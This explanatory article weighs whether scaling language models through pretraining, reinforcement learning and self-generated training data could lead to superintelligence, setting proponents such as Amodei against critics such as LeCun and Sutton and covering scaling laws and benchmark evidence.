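# Can Scaled-Up Language Models Reach Superintelligence? The Claim and the Case Against It

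## How language models are trained and what superintelligence means

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on these models. For several years, developers made the models more capable mostly by making them larger and training them on more text. From about 2024, developers also trained them heavily on tasks by trial and error and had them reason at length before answering. Leading AI companies hold that this approach leads to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans across practically all intellectual work. The approach might produce superintelligence directly, or the models might take over AI research and find whatever is still missing. Critics doubt both routes. Some think the models learn in the wrong way, while others think the gains will be limited to tasks whose results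 a machine can check.

### From raw text to a working model

Language models are trained on text that a program has split into tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Given a sequence of tokens, the model estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model gets the first three words, and the loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 50%, 4.6 if it was 1%, and zero if it was 100%. The average loss over all the tokens of a test text is the cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity. Raising *e* to that power gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. For example, a loss of 0.69 corresponds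 to a perplexity of about 2.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, an algorithm works through a huge body of text. After each batch, it slightly adjusts the network's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the actual next tokens more likely. The model picks up grammar and chemistry without anyone programming them in, because they help it predict textbooks and forum posts. The result is a base model, which can plausibly continue almost any text but has no particular habit of answering questions. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes this stage in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) as training a compressor, since a good predictor can store text in fewer bits. In his view, most other techniques merely harness the intelligence that this process produces.

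Everything after pretraining is called post-training. Developers first train the base model to imitate good answers, which turns it into an assistant. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and the algorithm makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Much of the dispute concerns a few techniques from this stage. Synthetic data is training text that a model has written, rewritten or filtered, rather than text collected from people. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards a model when a program confirms that it has succeeded at a task, such as a maths problem. A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, and models trained through reinforcement learning to write long ones are called reasoning models. According to Raschka, pretraining supplies knowledge and post-training gives the model access to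 it, but whether post-training can also add abilities is disputed.

### What ten times the computation buys

Developers can forecast a model's loss before they pay for a training run by using a scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of many smaller runs. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known scaling law, named Chinchilla after their model, in 2022. It gives the loss as L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Their fitted values are E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.3392 and b = 0.2849.

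The first term, E, is the loss that remains because no model, however large, could predict the text perfectly. The second is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by the finite amount of training data.

For a model the size of Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the second term is 0.085 and the third is 0.142, which gives a loss of about 1.92. The computation needed for training grows roughly as N times D, so with ten times as much computation, the developer can make both N and D about 3.2 times larger. The two terms then shrink to 0.058 and 0.102, and the loss falls by 0.067, or 3.5%, to about 1.85. The (geometric) average probability that the model gives the true next token rises from 14.6% to 15.7%. Another tenfold increase in computation would reduce the loss by less, about 0.047.

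The formula's constants are uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, refitted the formula to 240 data points and got estimates of the floor and the data exponent that differ from the published ones by far more than chance would explain. The other constants were statistically compatible. New constants change the numbers in the example somewhat, but any formula of this form gives shrinking returns. The advice Hoffmann's team drew from the formula, on how to divide a budget between model size and data, has held up better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis in several ways and confirmed that advice. The exact shape of the curve can still be improved, and *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula whose errors are mostly lower than Chinchilla's.

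A factor of ten is also easier to reach than it sounds. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply the yearly gains from cheaper hardware (1.5 times), higher spending (2.5 times) and more efficient algorithms (3 times) to estimate that "effective compute" grows about tenfold a year. The formula also treats the quality of the text as fixed, but developers keep improving it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined the public model recipes and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on every combination. Over that period, better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. Their training runs were tiny by commercial standards, so the ratio may not hold for frontier models. In this debate, "scaling" includes improvements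 in algorithms and data as well as more chips.

### Why a lower loss is not the same as more intelligence

A 3.5% fall in loss does not correspond to any fixed gain in intelligence. Loss is an average over every token, so an error in the one step a proof depends on can add no more to the loss than confusing "big" with "large". Researchers also cannot predict from a loss value which abilities a model will have.

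On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. He proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay within them until they can better understand and monitor what AI does. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the post, lists what models could do at each level of loss. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of a chain of thought. Below 0.8, models made a leap in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics. At about 0.76, roughly a sixth below GPT-4's loss, they were solving long-open mathematical problems one after another. Pachocki adds that nobody knows how low the loss can go, and that near the limit a tiny drop might bring an enormous gain.

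Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own loss curve. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 paper that made scaling laws famous, calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three faults with it as the basis for a limit. The relevant fault here is that a base model's loss does not measure anything reinforcement learning adds afterwards. His figures appear in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese report on the post. The capability score is Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

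| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 have practically the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. OpenAI's losses can't be compared with Anthropic's, because the loss depends on the test text and how it is split into tokens. Even between successive models from one company, the same drop in loss doesn't bring the same gain in score. From Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the loss fell by 0.002 and the score rose by 4.7. From 5.1 to 5.2, the loss fell by 0.011, over five times as much, and the score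 rose by 4.8.

Kaplan also objects that developers under a limit could make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, and that they would shift their effort into heavier reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misbehaving models. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of the first problem: a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable.

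Pachocki himself listed advances outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his measure, so the two men hardly disagree on the facts. Loss is a good guide to ability, but not when the models being compared have had very different post-training, which has been normal since 2024.

### Why pretraining stopped being the whole plan

One reason for the change is that human text is finite. The Chinchilla recipe calls for about three times as much text for every tenfold rise in computation, and people do not write three times as much each year. Villalobos and colleagues projected in 2024 that, if trends continued, training sets would grow as large as the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past this limit fairly smoothly, with data that models generate by acting in simulations and in the real world. This is largely why synthetic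 data and reinforcement learning matter so much to the argument.

The other reason was GPT-4.5, a larger model in the old style that OpenAI released in early 2025 and many people found disappointing. Its loss fell to 0.876, from about 0.91 for GPT-4, so the scaling law had not failed. But the improvement was expensive, and reinforcement learning on a base model no better than GPT-4o gave o3 a higher score than the larger pretraining run gave GPT-4.5. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's chart that, apart from GPT-4.5, the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement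 learning became prominent.

The claim that pretraining has hit a wall is out of date. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The test sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the acceleration is a measurement artefact. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once. If so, part of the faster decline is catching up, and one shouldn't extrapolate it very far. Improvement in capability scores has not accelerated by close to a factor of seven.

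### What would count as superintelligence

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) vary, as do opinions on whether language models can reach it. Genewein and colleagues use the term for a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. They note that the first such system will be superhuman at many of these tasks, because current models already are.

Their definition of superintelligence is far more demanding, requiring a system to outperform large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. For example, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably beat them, in perhaps a tenth of the time. A system that excels in only one field, such as the Go program AlphaGo, does not qualify. A system that only matched human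 experts in every field would fall somewhere between their two definitions.

Much of the disagreement depends on these choices of definition. If the standard is the median human, the claim that language models can never be generally intelligent is hard to defend, because models are already proving theorems that specialists had failed to prove. A standard of "virtually all tasks" shifts the burden of proof to the optimists, since one broad and lasting gap, such as an inability to learn a new job from a little experience, is enough to keep a system below the bar. But Genewein and colleagues also allow millions of copies working together to count as a single system, which helps the optimists because numbers and speed can make up for some of what each copy lacks.

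It also matters whether one judges a finished model or the whole process that produces new ones. Their definitions draw on a mathematical theory of intelligence in which the ideal agent is a learning algorithm. They therefore hold that this agent's counterpart is the network together with its training method, scored over a lifetime of learning. A model that cannot learn while in use might fail a test that its developer would pass by training a successor every few months.

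### Three claims that go by one name

People who say that language models will or won't "lead to superintelligence" may mean any of three claims. The boldest is that scaling is enough to get there directly, through larger models, better data, more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Most arguments about how language models learn are aimed at this claim.

A weaker claim is that scaling produces systems good enough at AI research to invent whatever else superintelligence requires. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then most likely build still smarter AIs. Someone who believes this can accept nearly everything critics say about the flaws of language models, except that the models can't become very good at AI research.

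The third view is that scaling will produce very useful tools and nothing more. Refuting the boldest claim does not establish this view, because the systems might still invent what they lack. Even this view predicts a large change. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, even if the best models never got any smarter.

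## The case that this path leads to superintelligence

In February 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he was 90% confident of getting a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). He means AI systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in intellect and can do anything a person can do at a computer. One such system would not be a superintelligence by Genewein and colleagues' definition, but a country of them, counted as a single system, might well be.

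The argument behind this confidence has six premises, which different proponents stress to different degrees.

| | Premise | Question that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few general inputs, above all computation and broad data, determine how capable a model becomes. | Can these models learn on the job from little experience, or does that take a different method? |
| 2 | Reinforcement learning keeps adding ability as developers spend more on it, just as pretraining does. | Does reinforcement learning teach new abilities or bring out old ones? |
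| 3 | Training on enough kinds of task produces skill at other kinds, including those no machine can check. | Does skill at checkable tasks carry over to the rest? |
| 4 | A model's successful attempts can train a stronger successor. | Can a model learn from text that models wrote? How far can longer reasoning and selection go, and at what cost? |
| 5 | Models that are good at AI research can find whatever is still missing. | Could language models supply the ideas they lack? |
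| 6 | Supposed limits have kept giving way, so the remaining ones probably will too. | How have the forecasts of both sides fared? |

The sixth is an inference from history. The other five are empirical claims that experiments can support or undermine. The case doesn't need all of them to hold in full, because models that are good at AI research could make up for shortfalls elsewhere.

### A few inputs and a great deal of computation

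Amodei set out his version of the first premise in a 2017 document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It holds that clever new techniques matter very little and that seven things matter a lot. The first four are raw computation, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, and the length of training. The fifth is an objective that can scale without limit, meaning a score that a model can keep improving however large it gets. The last two, normalisation and conditioning, keep training numerically stable so that it doesn't break down as the network grows.

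Amodei thinks two objectives meet the fifth condition: predicting the next token, and reaching a goal, as in reinforcement learning. The reward for reaching the goal can be objective, as in maths and coding, or more subjective, as when people rate a model's answers. The document was not specifically about language models. Other researchers were then getting results by scaling up reinforcement learning in games such as Go and Dota, and Amodei thought the same few inputs explained progress everywhere.

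The best-known statement of a similar idea came two years later in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which found the same pattern in several fields over 70 years of AI research. Researchers built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped at first, but then progress levelled off and a more general method that could use far more computation overtook them. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat hand-built knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton concluded that two kinds of method, search and learning, seem to scale without limit.

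Proponents take this as advice to stop waiting for a theory of intelligence, choose a general method and scale it up. Language models seem well suited to this approach. On this view, a critic who says that a model lacks some essential component of thought is repeating the chess researchers' mistake.

But Sutton showed only that general methods tend to beat hand-built ones, not how far any particular general method will go. Deep search was general and scalable too, and it mastered chess without leading to general intelligence. Sutton also wanted agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", whereas in pretraining a model mostly learns what people have already discovered. He is himself a critic of language models. A proponent can answer that the model discovers things during reinforcement learning, but that makes the argument depend more on the second premise.

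### Reinforcement learning as a second scaling curve

According to Amodei, the change since 2017 is that reinforcement learning now shows the same kind of gains as pretraining. The gains are log-linear, so each tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points. If the first tenfold increase raises a model's score on a maths contest from 40% to 50%, the next should raise it to about 60%. Other companies have published such results for maths contests, and Amodei says Anthropic finds the same pattern across a wide variety of tasks.

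With log-linear returns, each equal gain takes ten times as much compute as the last. But if effective compute grows about tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, those returns produce a steady gain every year for as long as that growth lasts.

There is less public evidence for scaling reinforcement learning than for scaling pretraining. Patel pointed out that there is no publicly known scaling law for reinforcement learning, and Amodei did not offer one. Contest scores also can't rise above 100%, so any upward trend in them must eventually flatten, and researchers need a harder test to find out whether the underlying ability is still growing. The gap in capability scores between GPT-4o and o3 shows that post-training can add a great deal, but not how long the gains will continue.

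Amodei supports the third premise, that broad training generalises, with the history of OpenAI's early models. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow range of text (he recalls a lot of fan fiction), and getting better at predicting that text did not make it much better at predicting other kinds. GPT-2 was trained on web pages linked from Reddit, and it generalised. Amodei remembers giving the model a list of house prices and floor areas and watching it continue the pattern. It was doing a rough linear regression, which nobody had trained it to do.

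He thinks reinforcement learning is now going through the same transition. Developers began with maths contests, moved on to code and are now adding many other tasks. Patel asked why companies pay for practice environments that teach models to use individual programs such as Slack, if the models are supposed to be good at learning as they work. Amodei replied that the aim is to provide enough variety for general ability to emerge, not to cover every skill, just as pretraining doesn't try to cover every possible sentence. He admits that models need far more data than people do, but guesses that this doesn't matter.

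The analogy is weak in one respect, because scoring is harder in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. In pretraining, the next token is always there to compare with the prediction, so GPT-2's broad data could include poetry and political argument as easily as arithmetic. In reinforcement learning, someone has to build each task and find a way to score the result, so it is easy to train on a wide range of tasks only when they are easy to score. The models therefore have to generalise further than they did in 2019, from tasks with a clear score to tasks without one.

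Amodei's odds reflect this. He leaves a 10% chance of being wrong, and attributes about half of it to events such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories. The other half comes from his one technical reservation, which concerns tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. He expected models to do the whole job of coding within one or two years.

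Patel objected that a model that truly generalised would not need this distinction, since people get better at both kinds of task. Amodei answered that he is almost sure because Anthropic already sees substantial generalisation from verifiable tasks to the others. If he is wrong, he expects models to master all the verifiable tasks but only some of the others. He also has a hunch, which he puts at about 50%, that the country of geniuses will arrive within one to three years.

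### A model that trains its successor

Amodei's hypothesis leaves open where the data will come from once developers have used up most human text. In January 2025, shortly after OpenAI announced o3, the independent writer Gwern Branwen described a possible answer. He suggested that much of the point of a reasoning model such as o1, o3's predecessor, is to produce training data for the next model, and that serving customers is secondary. The loop works like this:

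1. The model makes many long attempts at a hard problem. Most fail, and even the successful ones wander into dead ends.
2. A verifier checks the final answers, and the developer keeps the attempts that succeeded.
3. The developer removes the dead ends, which leaves a clean line of reasoning from the problem to the answer.
4. The next model trains on these clean solutions. It learns to produce fairly directly what its predecessor found only after a long search.
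5. The new model makes long attempts at problems that were out of reach before, and the cycle repeats. At any point, the developer can also train a small, cheap model to imitate the large one.

Long reasoning lets a model perform like a much larger one, though each answer takes much more computation. The loop trains the model on these answers, so in effect the model learns from the work of a better model that hasn't been built yet.

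Reinforcement learning needs some successes to start from. Patel (2023), in *Will scaling work?*, a debate between an invented believer and an invented sceptic, had already described how a success rate of 1 in 100 might become 10 in 100 and then 90 in 100. A model that solves a certain kind of problem once in 100 attempts has about a 95% chance of at least one success if it tries one such problem 300 times, but a model that succeeds once in a million attempts will almost certainly produce nothing to learn from. Better pretraining helps reinforcement learning partly by raising this starting rate.

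This scheme is modeled on AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games entirely by playing against itself. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains that AlphaZero's neural network estimates how good a position is and which moves are promising. A tree search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations. The network plays better with the search than alone, so training on the resulting games improves the network, which in turn improves the next round of search. Repeating this took AlphaZero from random to superhuman play without any human games. Nothing special happened when it passed the human level, which is relevant to the concern that AI will stall there.

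Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how the results of this kind of training change with the amount of computation. He used Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board, because he could adjust its difficulty by changing the board's size. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, then played saved versions of them against each other.

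Once a model had begun to improve, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 points of Elo, the rating system used in chess. A player with a 500-point advantage wins about 95% of games. Jones found no sudden jumps, and results from small boards predicted those on larger ones. He also found that a model trained with ten times as much computation could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search during a game. If something similar holds for language models, a developer can pay for a lot of reasoning during training and then sell a model that needs much less of it.

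The same experiments show why longer reasoning is not enough on its own. When Jones gave a fixed network more and more search, its strength rose along an S-shaped curve and levelled off. Gwern concluded that search soon stops helping unless a better model guides it, which is why the results of search have to go back into training. Training also levels off. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) notes that the published curves for AlphaZero and its predecessor AlphaGo Zero show minimal improvement late in training. A larger network might have improved further with the same compute, but no network of a fixed size keeps improving indefinitely.

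Board games also have advantages that most work lacks. The rules determine the winner instantly and without error, and self-play always provides an opponent of the right strength. A language model needs a steady supply of suitable problems and a reliable way to check its answers. The computation required also grows quickly with difficulty. In Hex, each extra row and column multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven, so going from 9×9 to 11×11 would take about 49 times as much. Mathematics might be like a small board and politics or fiction like much larger ones, though this is only an analogy. Jones also warned that the smooth curves might be peculiar to Hex.

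Gwern was trying to work out why OpenAI's staff had become so optimistic, and he did not believe that the company had built AGI or was about to. Until researchers saw real far transfer, meaning that training on one kind of problem improves performance on very different kinds, he thought the method might turn out to be a trick that raises benchmark scores once, after which progress would return to its old pace. The gains since o3 make a single jump look unlikely, at least in mathematics and programming. But answers are easiest to check in those fields, so the gains are weak evidence about far transfer.

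### The record of limits that gave way

Proponents often argue from the failures of earlier sceptics. Their favourite example is MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems released in 2021, when the best models solved about 5% of them. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", the paper that introduced the benchmark, said that solving it with larger models and budgets would be impractical if the trends continued, and that the field would probably need new algorithms. A year later the best score was 50%, above the range professional forecasters had given, and by 2024 it was over 90%.

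Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this style of argument popular with *From GPT-4 to AGI*, an essay in his June 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. The essay is now mainly of historical interest. He added up, in orders of magnitude, the growth in computation, the gains in algorithmic efficiency and the gains from "unhobbling", which meant giving models tools and letting them reason before answering. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He expected effective compute to grow about 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4, so he thought another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was likely. He therefore called it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

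There are many similar examples. The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker pointed to gaps in ChatGPT's common sense that, according to Patel, GPT-4 fixed a month later. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, said in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall. AGI Friday's *Gary the Bear Doubles Down* points out that Google announced its powerful PaLM model the next month, and ChatGPT followed later that year. In 2023, Patel's invented sceptic complained that GPT-4 could complete only 1.7% of the real programming tasks in the SWE-bench benchmark. By February 2026, Amodei was saying that some engineers at Anthropic no longer write any code themselves.

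Patel's believer generalizes from such cases, arguing that if deep learning had a hard ceiling, we would expect models to have hit it before they developed common sense and early reasoning. The believer sees no reason for the limit to lie exactly between mediocre and advanced reasoning.

This is a good reply to anyone who declares a task impossible for language models without explaining why. But larger models overcame only some of the limits, and researchers overcame others by changing the method. People used to say, fairly, that language models think in a single pass and can't carry out long chains of reasoning, but developers then trained them to write such chains. Aschenbrenner conceded that pretraining on scraped text would run into a "data wall" and that progress would level off without something new, which developers did find. So the record is good evidence that a well-funded and determined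 field gets past obstacles, but weaker evidence that the current method needs no further ideas.

In *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say it isn't clear whether language models can reach superintelligence. But they expect researchers to keep overcoming the obstacles, if necessary with a different kind of AI.

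### What the companies say they are aiming for

In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was "a superintelligence research company" before anything else and that most of the path ahead was "now lit". He also called the use of AI tools to build better AI "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". That October, Pachocki said deep learning systems could be less than a decade away from superintelligence, according to Briefly's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*.

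At the same event, Altman set a target of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. Altman and Pachocki (2026) were more cautious in June, writing in *Built for broad benefit* that by that date AI systems "may" do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research, working with its human researchers. They still expect AI research done by AI to determine the pace of progress within a few years.

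By November 30, 2026, OpenAI was arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, though its *People must remain in control of the future* also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal would require developers to have safeguards in place before each step up in capability.

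*Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, published in Faster, Please!, calls Altman "hardly a disinterested observer". Neither is Amodei, since both run companies whose value depends on investors believing forecasts like these.

But not everyone who believes this path leads to superintelligence welcomes it. Altman said in July 2026 that superintelligence would be "hugely positive", according to Fortune (2026). Amodei has put the chance that AI causes a collapse of civilisation at 10% to 25%, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代：AI指数级增长中的安全红线与文明契约* (2026), a Chinese summary of an interview. In September he called the exponential pace of AI development a "warning sign" and said "We need to slow down", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Yudkowsky and Soares fear superintelligence however it is built, and titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone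 Dies*.

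## The case that language models learn the wrong way

Some of the best-known researchers in AI think that scaling will fail because language models learn the wrong way. They blame training on text, the lack of goals and experience, or a network that stops changing once training ends. If they are right, the optimists' first premise, that computation and broad data matter far more than clever techniques, is false. Several have founded companies to build an alternative, so, like Altman and Amodei, they have money at stake.

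### A hundred terabytes by the age of four

Yann LeCun left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist in 2025 and has since founded AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. His best-known argument is a calculation, which IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reports from a recent interview.

A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the text publicly available online. At about three bytes per token, that is 60 to 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second to the brain, which comes to 115 terabytes. By age four, then, a child has taken in about as much raw data by eye as the largest models get from text. LeCun concludes that text captures only a narrow,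 abstract slice of human knowledge, and that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The calculation is correct, but bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because most of what the eye sends is nearly identical to what it sent a moment before. By the same count, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour takes in 7.2 gigabytes, as much as 24,000 books of 100,000 tokens each. The comparison also weakens the common complaint that language models need far more data than people do, since they don't when data is measured in bytes.

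People blind from birth receive none of these 100 terabytes, and they grow up as intelligent as anyone else. Human intelligence therefore doesn't depend on the quantity of data LeCun calculated. It may still depend on contact with the world, since blind people hear, touch and move.

Leading models also train on images now, so an argument about text alone no longer applies to them. But training on images hasn't fixed the weakness LeCun has in mind. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compared children with vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text, on six cognitive tasks. The models did relatively well on vocabulary, sentence understanding and maths. On mental rotation, imagining how a shape looks when turned, they scored about as well as guessing, and even commercial frontier models did not do well. So LeCun may be right that the models are missing something about space, even though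 his arithmetic doesn't show it.

### Predicting the gist instead of the words

LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. It predicts an abstract summary of the raw data, so it can ignore details that don't matter, whereas a language model predicts the exact next token.

Training starts with two views of the same thing, such as two frames of one video. A network called an encoder turns each view into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and is trained so that the embedding of one view predicts the embedding of the other. Giving every input the same embedding would make this prediction trivial, so a second term in the objective keeps the embeddings spread out. Training minimises E[ℓ(f(x), f(x′))] + Ω(f), where f is the encoder, x and x′ are the two views, ℓ is the prediction error and Ω is the penalty for embeddings that are not spread out.

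LeCun wants to pair such a system with another that acts and learns from the consequences. In one early result, a robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 followed commands to move particular objects it had not seen before. Planning of this kind still works only for fairly short, specific tasks.

In October 2026, Balestriero and LeCun published *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, which looked like direct evidence for LeCun's approach. The paper compared a tiny text JEPA with language models up to 660 times its size. The hypothesis in the title is that as models grow, those that learn from text and those that learn from images come to represent the world in the same way.

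The test uses 1,024 images with captions. For each image, an image model called DINOv2 picks the ten most similar images in the set. For the matching caption, the text model picks the ten most similar captions. The score is the average overlap between the two lists.

| Text model | Parameters | Overlap with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text JEPA | 109 million | 0.184 |
| Next-token model, same texts | 109 million | 0.111 |
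| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | 0.151 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 0.154 |
| Guessing | | 0.010 |

The JEPA trained on texts describing 940 million web images, with two descriptions of the same image as its two views. After 21.6 million training samples, it matched the score that next-token prediction reached after 900 million. Balestriero and LeCun explain the gap by showing that next-token prediction has the form of a JEPA with badly chosen views. It pairs the start of a document with its continuation, which share the author's wording as well as the subject, so the network uses part of its embedding to represent style. Independent descriptions of the same scene don't have this problem because they have only the scene in common. In a smaller experiment on photo captions, the scene accounted for 80% of the JEPA's embedding and 61% of the next-token model's.

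*Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (Cadot, 2026), an article in the French magazine Numerama, presented the study as possible proof that a language model's size does not determine its quality. That claim goes much too far, because the study measures agreement with an image model and doesn't test whether the JEPA can reason. An encoder of this kind also can't generate text.

The JEPA also had to be told which texts described the same image, and a captioning model that can see images had written two of the three texts for each one. When the researchers replaced those captions with a text-only paraphrase, the score in a smaller run fell from 0.107 to 0.060. The JEPA's win over the big language models therefore depends on captions from a model that can see images. Its win over the next-token model is more convincing because that model read the same texts, so the result doesn't depend on the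 captions.

The same figures count against the claim that text can't teach a model about the visible world. Qwen2.5-72B scored 15 times better than guessing. In another of the study's tests, the researchers aligned the caption embeddings of Qwen3-8B, another language model, with DINOv2's image embeddings, without using any matched pairs. They could then sort pictures into ten categories with 83% accuracy. That would be impossible if the language model's representation of the world bore no relation to how things look. Balestriero and LeCun call next-token prediction a "remarkably inefficient" route to such representations, which seems fair, but an inefficient method can still produce them if companies are willing to pay for it.

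### Imitation without a goal

Richard Sutton's objection would apply even to a model trained on unlimited video. He thinks language models learn the wrong kind of lesson, namely what a person did in a given situation. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, he told Patel that such a model can predict what a person would say but not what will happen.

Sutton sees intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and he argues that predicting the next token isn't a goal because it changes nothing in the world. Without a goal, no action is right or wrong, so the model has nothing to check its knowledge against. He therefore rejects the popular idea that human text gives a model a good starting point for learning from experience, because a starting point is a first guess at some truth, and he says text prediction has no truth to guess at.

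Patel replied that developers do give models goals, and that a model that wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad has the goal of solving the problems. He said imitation matters because it gets the model enough early successes for reinforcement learning to build on. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case because its consequences can be calculated, whereas a model has to learn the consequences of acting in the physical world by observing them.

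That answer narrows his claim a good deal. A coding agent writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. It has a goal, and it finds out what happens when it acts. Its parameters stay fixed, so it doesn't keep what it learned after the session ends, but that is an objection about continual learning rather than imitation.

Sutton also concedes that nothing in principle prevents researchers from starting with human knowledge and adding experience. But he says that, historically, people who start that way have become attached to the human knowledge, and more scalable methods have overtaken them. This may still happen, but the AI companies' turn to reinforcement learning suggests that they are not so attached to pretraining.

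The two men also disagreed about how children learn. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare it safely, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepts this but thinks copying adds only a little to what people learn by trial and error. Babies wave their hands and see what happens, and no one shows them which muscles to move. He thinks that if we understood a squirrel, we'd be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

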